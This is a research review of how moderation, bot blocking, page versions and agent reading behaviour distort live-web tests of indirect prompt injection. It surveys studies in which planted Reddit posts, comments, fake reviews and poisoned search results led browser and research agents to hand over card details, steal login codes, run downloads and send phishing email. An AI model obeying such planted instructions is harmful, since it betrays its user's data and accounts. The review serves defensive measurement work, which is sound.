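# How page changes, content moderation and bot blocking distort prompt injection tests on the live web

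## What has to happen before an injection on a real website can succeed?

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating in a browser. An agent asked to compare three vacuum cleaners, for example, might open shop pages, reviews and forum threads. One current example is OpenAI's ChatGPT extension for Chrome, which can compare information from a user's open tabs, according to Moon (2026) in *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks*. Its Work mode can also fill in forms, send messages and download files, as Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*.

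A single page often holds text by many people, and the agent reads all of it. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of the security of such agents, lists user comments, forum posts and advertisements among the material that goes into the agent's language model. The user's request also enters the model as text, and the model can mistake other people's text for part of its instructions. In an indirect prompt injection ("injection" for short), an attacker exploits this weakness by placing instructions in content the agent will read, to make it act against its user's wishes.

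Suppose a forum thread about the three vacuum cleaners contains a reply claiming that prices have changed, and that anyone comparing the models must first open a certain link and sign in. A human shopper would probably scroll past. An agent might treat the reply as a step in its task, open the link and type its user's password into a page that the attacker runs. The most effective attacks increasingly take this form, a believable story rather than a blunt command, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Forums are a realistic place for them. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, cite a case in which instructions hidden in Reddit posts misled Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025)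 likewise lists forums and social media posts, along with emails and shared documents, as places where an agent may meet hostile text. (OpenAI has since shut down Atlas, its own browser, as Hale reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026).)

To find out how easily attackers can hijack an agent, researchers plant instructions and run the agent many times. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent follows the planted instructions. This rate mostly reflects the agent when the researchers built the website themselves, but on somebody else's website the attack can fail well before the instructions reach the agent.

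### The five steps

For the planted reply in the vacuum cleaner thread to work, five things have to happen in the same run.

1. The text is still on the page. Forum staff, volunteers or a spam filter may have deleted or hidden the reply (moderation), and the site's owners may have rearranged or removed the page for reasons of their own.
2. The site admits the agent. Many sites have a bot gate, meaning any check or refusal that stops automated visitors, such as a CAPTCHA puzzle or an "access denied" page. An agent stuck there never sees the thread.
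3. The version of the page that the site serves to the agent contains the text. Sites vary their pages by account, place and device, so a reply that is on the researcher's screen may be missing from the agent's copy.
4. The agent reaches the text and reads it. It has to pick this thread out of the search results, open it and get as far as the reply.
5. The agent acts on the text. It opens the link and signs in.

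An agent that opens a page may not read all of it. Some agents work from screenshots and see only what fits on the screen, so they miss a reply far down a thread unless they scroll. Others work from the page's code or from its accessibility tree, a text outline that browsers also supply to screen readers. Coding agents, which edit software instead of browsing, can also miss text. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent whose file-reading tool fetches 200 lines at a time by default, so an instruction further down a long file could go unread. They had to check whether the agent reached the end of the file, and found that it generally did.

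The five steps translate directly into a formula. Write T for the text being on the page, A for the site admitting the agent, V for the served version containing the text, R for the agent reading it and O for the agent obeying it. The raw success rate, which is successful attacks divided by all runs attempted, is then a product:

raw success rate = P(T) × P(A | T) × P(V | T, A) × P(R | T, A, V) × P(O | T, A, V, R)

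The upright bar means "given that". P(A | T) is the share of runs in which the site let the agent in, counting only runs in which the text was still up. Each later factor counts only the runs that passed every earlier step. Since the factors are multiplied, the product is zero if any factor is zero, however susceptible the agent is to injection.

A run counts as an exposure when the injection was on the page served to the agent and the agent read it, in other words when T, A, V and R all hold. The first four factors multiplied together give the exposure rate. The fifth factor is the per-exposure success rate, or successful attacks divided by the number of exposures. In short:

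raw success rate = exposure rate × per-exposure success rate

Researchers working on related problems have made much the same split. Day and colleagues write the success rate against coding agents as reachability (whether the agent opened the file with the injection) times compliance (whether it then ran the attacker's command). *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which deals with attacks that plant false memories in AI assistants, multiplies the rates at which the attack stores the memory, the assistant later retrieves it, and the assistant then uses it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tests separately whether a search component fetches a malicious document and whether the document then changes what the system does. The same multiplication applies to browser agents because it is just the chain rule of probability.

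The chain rule holds even when the steps influence one another, as they probably do here, but it doesn't justify multiplying a moderation rate from one study, a blocking rate from another and an obedience rate from a laboratory. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with product recommendation systems, in which a search stage and a re-ranking stage choose the product descriptions that the language model sees. Earlier tests had skipped both stages and given the doctored description directly to the model. One attack, a fixed text telling the model to drop its task and follow the attacker, raised products in the rankings more than any other attack when the researchers held the search results fixed. When the descriptions also had to get through search, the same attack lost more of them at that stage than any other, because the added text diluted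 the words that the search matched on. On a forum, the wording that influences an agent most may similarly be the wording that a moderator deletes soonest.

The formula assumes that an attack can succeed only if the agent reads the text. This assumption can fail if the attacker's goal is something the agent might do anyway. For example, a planted reply that only asks for a recommendation of brand X will seem to work whenever the agent already prefers brand X. Researchers can avoid this by choosing goals that leave an unmistakable trace. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) compare single agents with teams of agents on simulated websites. They count a password theft as complete only if the exact stored username and password appear in the attacker's server log.

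### What the per-exposure rate measures

Only the per-exposure success rate measures the agent's own resistance. The exposure rate mostly reflects moderation, bot blocking, page versions and the route the agent happened to take. Malla and Siby therefore conclude that a low attack success rate is evidence of robustness only when exposure is high. They report success over all runs and over exposed runs. If an agent never reached the planted text and gave no warning, they label the run "inconclusive" and do not credit the agent with a defence.

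The formula separates reading from obeying too cleanly, because an agent can avoid a page on purpose. Malla and Siby count a run as a successful defence if the agent avoids the planted text and explicitly warns its user about the manipulation. That rule seems fair, though it excludes agents that avoid the text without warning the user. In a scenario where agents looked for help on a forum, adding safety instructions made most of the single agents less likely to reach the malicious post, a benefit that a per-exposure rate alone would miss. Other runs in the same scenario missed the post by accident, which should not count as resistance. Some agents met an error at the checkout and gave up before searching the forum, and in some teams one agent summarised the post without having read its body.

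Failure after reading is also ambiguous, because an agent may be willing to obey but fail to do so. Malla and Siby traced 22 of the 26 failed attacks on teams of GPT-based agents in the forum scenario to an agent wrongly concluding that it lacked a tool. Korgul and colleagues note that when an agent stops halfway through an attack that needs many steps, it may have refused to continue or not known how to. They avoid this problem by counting a single click on the planted button or link as success.

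Other researchers measure the stages separately. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) record whether the injection diverted the agent from its user's task and, separately, whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. *ANGLER* (2026) also separates engaging with injected content from completing the malicious objective, because an agent may abandon the attacker's path before the end. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) has separate indicators for reaching the attacker's page, interacting with it, and meeting the goal of the particular attack. It adds that results are difficult to compare across studies because their criteria for success differ. Readers therefore need to know what counted as acting on the text to interpret a per-exposure rate. In the vacuum cleaner case, counting opened links would give a different rate from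 counting passwords handed over, even in the same runs.

### Why failed attacks look alike

A confound is a factor that changes the result and can be mistaken for the factor under study. In a test of how well an agent resists injections, anything that affects whether the agent sees the injection is a potential confound. A typical results table reports the success rate but not why attempts failed. An attempt counts as a failure if the agent read the reply containing the injection and refused, but also if the reply was deleted, a CAPTCHA blocked the agent, the site served a version of the page without the reply, or the agent opened a different thread.

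Suppose a company tests two agents on the same forum and finds that attacks succeed less often against one of them. That agent may have a more resistant model, it may run in a browser that triggers the forum's bot gate more often, or the company may have tested it a week later, after a moderator had cleaned up the thread. The company cannot tell from the success rates alone which of these explains the difference.

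Day and colleagues measured the same ambiguity in experiments on coding agents. Attacks succeeded less often when the injection was in the third level of a project's folders rather than the second, because the agent opened the file less often. Its compliance after opening the file stayed about the same. Attacks also succeeded less often in projects whose code was split into many interacting parts, but there the agent opened the file almost as often as before and complied less. Day and colleagues recommend reporting reachability and compliance separately because the two drops look similar in success rates alone, and because different failures call for different defences. When moderation stops an attack on a forum, for example, the forum's operator learns something about the moderation, but the agent's maker still doesn't know whether the agent would have complied.

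### Replicas and live websites

Most injection benchmarks avoid the problem by running on replicas, which are copies or imitations of websites that researchers host themselves and can reset between runs. WASP, by Evtimov and colleagues, uses a forum that imitates Reddit and a clone of GitLab, a site where programmers work on shared code. Both hold pages scraped from the originals and are isolated from the live web so that attacks cannot affect real users. The attacker can do only what an ordinary user could do, such as posting an issue or a comment. TRAP, by Korgul and colleagues, runs on clones of six popular sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, and puts its injections in places that users can edit.

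On sites like these, no outside moderator deletes the planted text, no bot blocker stops the agent, and the researchers decide what the page contains. They have therefore set P(T), P(A | T) and P(V | T, A) in the formula to one.

Even on a replica of a website, the agent may never read the injected text, and this is more likely when the task is longer and gives the agent more freedom. Evtimov and colleagues largely avoid this problem by sending the agent straight to the page with the injection. In one of Malla and Siby's scenarios, the user's request told the agent to follow the malicious link, and every run reached the attacker's page. In their forum scenario, the agent had to find the planted post itself, and some runs never reached it.

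In a live-web test, the agent visits real public websites that the researchers control only partly or not at all. These tests are more realistic, but the researchers give up control over whether the injected text survives, whether the site lets the agent in and which version of the page it serves. The realism matters because people use their agents on the live web. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which grades injection benchmarks by how closely they match real use, gives only partial marks for environment to a benchmark that uses templated pages instead of live web content.

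The two designs measure different things. A replica on which every agent reads the injection measures what happens after an agent reads hostile text. A live-web test can measure how often an attacker who posts on a real forum would succeed despite moderation and bot blocking. The raw success rate is the right figure for that purpose, provided the site treats the test agent as it would an ordinary user's agent. The two rates should not be compared directly, because the replica's is close to a per-exposure rate, while the live-web rate is lowered by every run in which the agent never saw the text.

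## How have researchers tested injections on real websites?

Few researchers have planted an injection on a public website that somebody else runs, and those who did kept the test small. An injection on a busy forum could hijack strangers' agents, and a fake recommendation can mislead human readers too. Most tests on "real websites" therefore use an obscure page on a public site, a site the researchers built, saved copies of real pages, or search results with the injection added before they reach the agent, instead of ordinary public pages. Each method fixes the outcome of some of the five steps in advance, so only the remaining steps can affect the result.

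### Posts on Reddit

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test on a public platform in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. They attacked two commercial agents: Computer Use, which lets Anthropic's Claude model operate a computer, and MultiOn, which worked through a Chrome extension. In their attack, the agent looks for information on a platform such as Google or Reddit, lands on the attacker's post, and follows its link to the attacker's own website, where it finds instructions to do something harmful.

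Li and colleagues used a fictional product, an "AI-Enhanced German Refrigerator", as bait. They registered a domain for it, wrote product specifications and a privacy notice, and got the site into Google's index. A form on the site asked for credit card details, which they did not save. They also wrote a few posts about the fridge on Reddit and created a forum there called "AI Fridge".

The researchers chose an obscure product so that they could get their posts into search results without flooding busy pages and disturbing real users. This also made the posts unusually easy to find. An attacker targeting agents that shop for ordinary fridges would have to compete with every other thread about fridges.

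Li and colleagues explain that they route the agent through a second website to keep the harmful instructions off Reddit, where they might lead to detection and a ban. The Reddit post needs only a link and a line telling the agent to complete the user's request on the linked site. The attack is therefore already adapted to moderation, although the researchers did not measure how long such posts stay up.

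For the card theft, they put an address and a card number in Computer Use's system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before its task. The agent gave up such data in 10 of 10 trials when it reached the malicious site through Reddit, and in 0 of 10 when they gave it the link directly. The Reddit trials all used the same post, which contained only an instruction and the link. With ten trials per condition, the true rate could be as low as about 69% through Reddit and as high as about 31% through the direct link (exact 95% confidence intervals), but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

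Li and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on the trust that agents place in established platforms. That may well be right, but agents arriving from Reddit had also just read an instruction to complete the request on the linked site, while agents given only the link had not. Separating the effect of Reddit's reputation from that of the post's wording would require putting the same words on an unknown website.

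Most of the trials began with the agent already at the post. Li and colleagues say they also tested the whole sequence from the search onward, to check that it worked, but they don't report how often the agent found a post on its own. They argue that a determined attacker could make an encounter likely by placing many posts on popular pages. This assumes that the posts stay up, which is less likely for many posts on popular pages than for a few in a forum nobody visits. The 10 out of 10 result is therefore close to a success rate per exposure, rather than the chance that a Reddit post will successfully attack an agent browsing the site.

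Two further experiments used the same route. In one, the Reddit posts sent the agent to a deliberately suspicious website offering a VPN program, and Computer Use downloaded and ran the file in all 10 trials. In the other, the agent sent a phishing email from the user's account to the user's parent. Li and colleagues tried two versions of the email five times each, and all 10 attempts succeeded. For this experiment, they assumed the user's login details were in the system prompt, because Computer Use did not allow the user to log in to Gmail beforehand.

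All these rates are for a single agent. Several attacks worked on MultiOn in early tests, but organisational changes took the product offline before Li and colleagues began recording success rates.

Security researchers at browser companies have also used Reddit, but to demonstrate a flaw rather than estimate a rate. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, described an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser in *Agentic Browser Security*. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. In the demonstration, when a user viewing the post clicks Comet's button to summarise the page, the agent looks up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requests a one-time login code and reads the code in the user's Gmail. It then posts both the address and the code as a reply to the comment,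 and the attacker can use them to take over the Perplexity account.

Here the user has already completed the first four steps: the comment is posted, Reddit has let in the user's own browser, and the text is on the open page that the agent must summarise. The fifth step still depends on Reddit, because the stolen data leaves through a Reddit reply. If the user is logged out or automatic replies are blocked, the theft could fail even though the agent fully obeyed the injection. A test that counted only stolen codes would record such a run as a failed attack.

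Brave followed this up in October 2025 with *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, which describes an attack on Comet through screenshots and one on Fellou, another AI browser, through ordinary navigation to a website. SecurityWeek later reported that researchers at the security company Zenity had shown that one comment planted in an X thread could give an attacker control of ChatGPT Atlas across websites where the user was logged in, after the user made a harmless request. Notebookcheck reported that at the 2026 Black Hat security conference, Zenity showed takeovers of five AI browsers, including Comet, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome, through ordinary content such as emails, calendar invitations and links under social media posts.

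These demonstrations are good evidence that released products have the weakness, but one successful run, without a count of all attempts, is not enough to estimate how often an attack would work.

### Websites that the researchers own

A researcher who owns the website can repeat an attack many times without exposing the public or waiting for a moderator. These tests use a real agent product and a page on the internet, but the site is set up for the experiment.

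For *Mind the Web*, researchers built City-Explorer, a travel site where visitors can log in and leave comments. Acting as ordinary visitors, they posted comments containing instructions in text or images, then asked agents to summarise or analyse the page. They demonstrated attacks on OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator, but measured success rates only on Browser Use, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and language model. Attacks that stalled the agent or redirected it to another site succeeded in 90–100% of trials, and attacks that stole files or posted on social media succeeded in 80–100%.

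Summarising a page is about the most favourable task for an attacker, because the agent has a reason to read every comment. The researchers also reworded some of the harder attacks to suit particular models. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who can test and revise attacks beforehand. A patient criminal could do the same, but without the site's owner guaranteeing that each new comment stays up.

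The agents reached other people's websites only after being hijacked. One comment got Do Browser to join a Google Meet call with the camera on, another got it to post a false confession of theft on Twitter, and a third sent Operator to the BBC's site. The researchers used test accounts for actions on outside platforms. If one of these platforms had blocked the agent, the attack would have failed at the last step, even though the injection on City-Explorer had worked.

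Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test of the same kind in *Voluntary Servitude*. They put one page of reviews on their own domain and asked four browser agents for a recommendation. Their main attack is a fake review that reports a safety hazard at competing firms, so that the agent rules them out and recommends the attacker's firm. The review gives the agent no instructions, so it is not strictly an injection, but they also tested an ordinary injection for comparison. They ran each attack 20 times on each agent.

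| Browser agent | Chose attacker's firm after ordinary injection | Chose attacker's firm after fake hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 20% | 100% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 0% | 60% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 0% | 20% |

The fake hazard clearly did better on Edge and Comet. The evidence for Codex is weak because 20% is only four trials out of 20, and a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten even if the two attacks were equally effective.

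The differences between agents are more useful here. All four read the same page, yet ordinary injection worked always, occasionally or never, depending on the agent. Moderation, bot blocking and page versions cannot easily explain these differences, because the researchers controlled the page. They had earlier given similar pages directly to language models, without a browser, and ordinary injection succeeded on 66.0% of queries. The browsers run their own models, prompts and filters, so a result from a model alone is a poor predictor for any one of them.

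Zendel and colleagues also tested what happens when a search component has to find the page first. They ran this test on collections of nine or ten review pages, two of which contained fake reviews, rather than on the live web. The component returned its top three pages for each query. When it matched words, it fetched a poisoned page for 89% of queries, and the attack succeeded on 57% of all queries. When it compared meanings instead, it fetched a poisoned page for 5% of queries, and the attack succeeded on 1% of all queries. A test that began with the page already open would not have shown this difference.

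Even when researchers own a page, an AI system may not read its current text. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, studied AI search services, which fetch web pages to answer users' questions. They put unguessable codes, not injections, on their own pages, asked the services to repeat the codes, and compared the answers with their server logs. A correct code showed that the service had read that part of the page, and the log showed whether it had fetched the page afresh.

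The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused copies of pages they had fetched for other users. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. No service read text that appeared only through JavaScript, and xAI's service read only the first 0.5 megabytes of a page. A page that failed to load once could stay out of answers even after its owner repaired it.

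With such a service, a researcher who replaced the injection between runs could unknowingly test the old one twice. The risk should be smaller for an agent that opens the page in a real browser, which runs JavaScript and normally loads the page itself. But many AI products can both search and browse, so researchers have to check which one the product did during the test.

Monperrus (2026), in *Prompt Injection Experiment*, reversed the usual arrangement by putting hidden prompts on a personal website and waiting for visitors. For 11 days in April 2026, its pages served one of three prompts, chosen at random, in white letters one pixel high, invisible to people but present in the page's code. Hidden text is also common among injections that real attackers and site owners have planted. Zendel and colleagues cite *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026),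 which reports a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses. The crawl found injections on about 11,700 pages, some 70% of them in markup that only a machine reads.

Each of Monperrus's prompts asked the visitor to request a certain web address and include both a code identifying the prompt and the visitor's own name. A request with both would count as full confirmation that an agent had understood and obeyed. After Monperrus removed test traffic, the server log had 48 requests. Eleven carried a prompt's code (another tally on the same page gives ten), one carried a plausible name without a code, and none carried both.

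Monperrus interprets the requests with a code as partial successes, chiefly against GPTBot and Baiduspider, the crawlers of OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu. But the crawlers could also have sent the code just by copying the address that contained it, since crawlers collect web addresses from the pages they read and then visit them. GPTBot left the name blank or sent the unfilled placeholder from the prompt, which is what mechanical copying would produce. Monperrus accepts this explanation for another crawler, Bytespider, whose requests still included punctuation from the prompt.

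The results also do not include the number of visitors that loaded a page with a hidden prompt, so the experiment yields neither a raw nor a per-exposure success rate. Its visitors were mostly crawlers, which had no user's task to hijack. Monperrus had to stop after an unknown third party reported the hidden text to the hosting company as a policy violation, which shows that even on a personal website, somebody else may decide whether the text stays.

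### Copies of real pages

Some tests that sound live were not run on live websites. *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), an EMNLP demonstration paper by Johnson, Pham and Le, reports high success rates "across real websites" in its abstract. Their longer account, *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025), describes the method. The researchers took page code from real websites and ran it through BrowserGym, software that turns a page into text for a language model. They then inserted the attack into the resulting prompt, without planting anything on the sites.

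The attack was a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to make one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, issue a particular command, such as clicking on a banner advertisement on a tour company's site. The researchers optimised one string for each of five sites, using 25 user requests, and tested it on 200 requests per site. Even on the site where the attack did worst, 83% of the model's answers triggered the intended command.

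For a second attack, Johnson and colleagues copied real login pages and added a box containing a string designed to make the agent send the user's credentials elsewhere. They optimised the string on eight login pages and tested it on 11 others. It extracted both username and password on seven of the original eight pages but on only three of the 11 new ones. It extracted at least one of the two on six of the new pages. An attack that works on most of the pages it was optimised on may therefore fail on a different page.

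This affects what can be concluded from the 83%. The researchers inserted each string into the same page code they had optimised it for. The command to click on the advertisement identified it by a number that BrowserGym had assigned, and a new menu or banner on a live site could change that number. The strings also failed on two other language models. The test is a sound measure of how one model responds to a fixed page, but it doesn't show whether the text would have reached an agent on chess.com or Google Translate, two of the five sites.

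*LoginTrap* (2026) also started from real pages, choosing ones that matched tasks in Mind2Web, an established collection of web tasks. It cloned 80 pages and ran the attack, including the fake login page, in a local environment. The copies keep the clutter of commercial pages, which invented test sites often lack, but they don't expose the attack to the live sites' moderation or bot blocking.

### Text added to live search results

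In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found a compromise between copying the web and contaminating it. They tested three open-source systems (Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink) that run many web searches and write a report from the results. These deep-research agents depend on many of the same forums as browser agents, although they do not click through websites. Reddit alone supplied more than half of the user-written pages that each system retrieved.

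The searches were live and returned real results. When a result included a page the researchers had targeted, and only then, their software added a sentence promoting an invented product or business before passing the result to the agent. The researchers posted nothing publicly because they considered it unethical, and 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* also reports that they did not post on Reddit. Because they posted nothing publicly, they could not test OpenAI's and Google's commercial deep-research products, whose searches run on the companies' own servers.

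Zhang and colleagues' software recorded when it added the sentence, so they could measure how often a system was exposed to the injection separately from how often the injection succeeded. The table shows their results for 176 questions on subjects such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. They used one target page for each system and subject.

| System | Target page returned with added text | Report mentions the invented product, if returned | Report mentions it, all runs |
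|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, apart from rounding. The columns are easy to confuse. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues give 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text. In the detailed results, 38–51% is the share that mention the product among runs where the search returned the page. Across all runs, the share is 22–37%.

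Exposure also varied greatly by subject. Searches repeatedly returned online discussions of cancelling an internet subscription, but searches about weight-loss supplements never returned the target page. In a later experiment with 460 questions about poorly tested supplements, the search returned the altered text in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of all reports recommended a compound that does not exist. When the search returned the text, the attack succeeded 46.5% of the time, similar to the rates for Co-STORM and STORM in the table. The overall rate was lower mainly because the search returned the text less often.

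Bot blocking also affected the experiment. Reddit refuses the simple page requests that these systems make, so by default they see only the extract of about 25 words that accompanies a search result. The added sentence of about 13 words was therefore a large part of what the agent saw of the page. In a separate test, the researchers got whole threads from an archive of Reddit and added a passage of about 130 words at the end. Among runs in which the passage was returned, 52.5% of Co-STORM's reports mentioned the product, compared with 40.6% of STORM's and 29.7% of OmniThink's. Surrounding the injected text with a full thread thus weakened the attack only modestly on STORM and OmniThink, and not at all on Co-STORM.

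The test with short extracts has a more serious gap because it assumes that the attacker's sentence gets into the extract. A search engine chooses those 25 words from a thread that may contain thousands, so a new comment could stay on Reddit for months without ever appearing in the extract. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether posts would survive moderation or how long a search engine would take to index them. Their exposure rates are best read as the chance that an agent retrieves the right page when the text is already in place, which makes them upper limits on the exposure that a real comment on the same page would achieve.

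### Which steps each study measured

The table below compares the designs. "Fixed" means the researchers made the step certain or nearly certain to succeed, and "unmeasured" means the step could have failed but they did not report how often it did. No study measured any of the first three steps, so most of the evidence on moderation, bot blocking and page versions has to come from research that did not involve injections.

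| Study | Where the text was | Text stays up | Site admits agent | Served version has text | Agent reads text | Agent acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Posts on Reddit | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Fixed in most trials | Measured |
| Chaikin and Sahib | Comment on Reddit | Unmeasured | Fixed: user already there | Fixed: page already open | Fixed | Demonstrated, no rate |
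| *Mind the Web* | Comments on researchers' site | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed: agent told to summarise or analyse page | Measured |
| Zendel and colleagues, browser test | Reviews on researchers' site | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Measured |
| Monperrus | Hidden text on personal site | Fixed until a complaint | Unmeasured | Fixed | Unmeasured | Unclear: requests counted, but crawlers may only have copied links |
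| Johnson and colleagues | Copies of real pages | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | Live search results, altered in transit | Fixed | Mostly avoided by using search extracts | Fixed | Partly measured: page retrieval | Measured |

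## How long does planted text stay where the agent can find it?

If researchers post an injection on someone else's site, it may be gone before the agent visits. The chance that the text is still on the page, P(T), therefore depends on the delay between posting and testing. A test that finishes within an hour can have a much higher exposure rate than one that runs for a month with the same post and the same agent.

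There seems to be no published study of how long injections planted by researchers last on a moderated platform. The available evidence comes from studies of how quickly platforms remove ordinary posts and from surveys of injections that other people had already put on the web.

### How a post disappears

Some posts are removed before anyone reads them. According to *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026), Reddit's automated systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. The volunteers who run each subreddit (a Reddit forum) can also set their own filters.

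Many of these rules concern the account rather than the text. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of how Reddit users behave after a removal, counts removed posts by reason. The most common reason, with 87,123 posts, was that the author had too little karma, the score users earn from other people's votes. Another 37,972 posts were removed because the account was unverified, and 24,266 because it was new. These three reasons account for about 62% of the removals in the list, and spam for less than 6%.

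A researcher who registers a new account for a test could therefore lose the post before anyone has judged the injection. Real attackers seem to avoid this problem. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) found 43 hidden attacks in bug reports and proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, the median account was 2.8 years old when the attack was posted, and only two were less than a month old. A test from a new account may underestimate how long a careful attacker's post would last.

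Human moderators can still remove posts that get past the filters. Volunteers enforce each subreddit's rules, and Reddit staff enforce sitewide rules. In public moderation logs, *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) counted 12,336 removals of posts and comments, another 2,542 that moderators marked as spam, and 8,912 approvals. Moderators can approve a post that a filter has held back, so a missing post may reappear later the same day. On Wikipedia, any reader can undo an edit, which leaves the planted text only in the page's history.

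Researchers who create a subreddit for their test, as Li and colleagues did for their refrigerator, become its moderators. Only Reddit's filters and staff are then left to remove the posts, which makes the test easier than an attack on an established forum.

Moderators can also act against the account. In ChangeMyView, a subreddit for debates, a third removal within six months brings a temporary ban, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019). Someone who keeps reposting deleted injections from one account will find it increasingly hard to post them. On Twitter (now X), suspending an account takes down all its tweets, so one suspension could end a whole batch of runs. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) therefore counts account suspensions, deletions of single tweets, and users closing their own accounts separately.

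A post can also stay up but become hard for the agent to find. Platforms may rank posts by votes, age or predicted interest, and a low-ranked reply may sit below anything the agent reads. On a busy forum, the other posts alone may bury a new one. *Are Proactive Interventions for Reddit Communities Feasible?* (2021) explains that Reddit's administrators can quarantine a subreddit, which keeps it off the front page and out of search results.

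In *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), injections in the titles and bodies of new posts on a replica forum called Postmill mostly failed, because the busy feed quickly buried the posts and the agent never saw them. The injections came from software that watches an agent carry out a task, picks places on the page where an outsider could add text, and keeps revising the attack. The software also tried replies to existing posts. These worked best, probably because they appeared in threads that the agent was going to open anyway.

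Nobody had deleted the new posts, so P(T) was still one. Burial lowers P(R | T, A, V), the chance that the agent reads the text. A researcher who checks a post by opening its direct link will not notice that it has been buried.

After a failed attack, the software of Syros and colleagues checks whether the injection appeared in the input to the agent's language model. If the injection was there and the agent ignored it, the software rewords it. If it was absent or cut short, the software tries another place. Syros and colleagues don't say how many attempts failed because other content buried the injection, so the size of the effect is unclear. It is probably larger on a live forum, where people keep posting during the test.

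### When only the author can still see the post

Reddit's administrators can shadow ban a user, which hides the user's posts and comments from everyone else. The user still sees them and may not realise they are hidden.

Suppose a researcher posts the reply about vacuum cleaners, signs in with the same account the next morning, sees the reply and starts 100 runs. If the account is shadow-banned, agents using other accounts can't see the reply, and all 100 attacks fail. Because the researcher recorded that the text was up, the failures look like resistance to the injection.

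A test can also overcount exposures. If the agent's browser is signed in to the account that posted the reply, the agent may read the reply even when no real victim could see it.

Moderators on ChangeMyView can still see comments they have removed, unless the author deletes them. A researcher who moderates the test forum therefore shouldn't rely on a moderator account to check what is public.

A safer check is to open the thread while signed out or from an unrelated account, ideally with the same browser set-up as the agent, since some sites serve different pages to automated browsers. If the thread is in a quarantined subreddit, opening it from a direct link is still not enough, because the agent may need to find it through search.

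Some platforms show when text has been removed. When a moderator or administrator removes a Reddit comment, Reddit's API returns "[removed]" in place of its text. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) used this marker to identify about 4.6 million removed comments over ten months.

### How much moderators remove, and how quickly

Reddit reports that users shared more than 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, and that moderators and administrators removed over 150 million of them, or about 7%. Copyright complaints probably explain very little of this. Van der Sar reports in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit removed 258,855 items for that reason in the first half of 2026.

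The 7% is an average over everything people post, most of which breaks no rules. An injection that sends readers to an outside link is probably removed more often, but nobody seems to know how much more often.

To estimate how much text will be left after a given time, a researcher needs to know both how many posts moderators remove and how fast. Write r for the share of posts that they eventually remove, and F(t) for the share of those removals that happen within time t of posting. Ignoring posts that moderators restore or authors delete, the share still up is

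S(t) = 1 − r × F(t)

S(t) is the value of P(T) for a run that takes place at time t after posting. It depends on both the share of injections that moderators eventually remove and how quickly they remove them. Suppose nine in ten removals happen within a week. Then 55% of injections will still be up after a week if moderators eventually remove half of them, and about 94% will be if they eventually remove only 7%.

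Most of the research measures how quickly moderators remove content. *Hybrid Approaches* checked Reddit comments again after 24 hours, because earlier work had found that moderators remove most rule-breaking comments within that time. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) waited a week, because a preliminary study had found that removals were most frequent in the first three days. A recheck of 452,000 comments more than two months after posting showed that the one-week check had caught 92.89% of the removals.

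Studies like these can miss the earliest removals, because a post that disappears before collection never enters the data. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* collected tweets about ten minutes after posting, so it could not rule out earlier removals. But some explicit violations were still up by then, which suggests that Twitter removed little in the first ten minutes. The tweets date from September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company and relaxed its enforcement, so the finding may not describe X today.

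The interval between checks also limits how precisely a study can time removals. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) checked posts on the Facebook pages of US news organisations every 24 hours, so its removal times can be off by up to a day.

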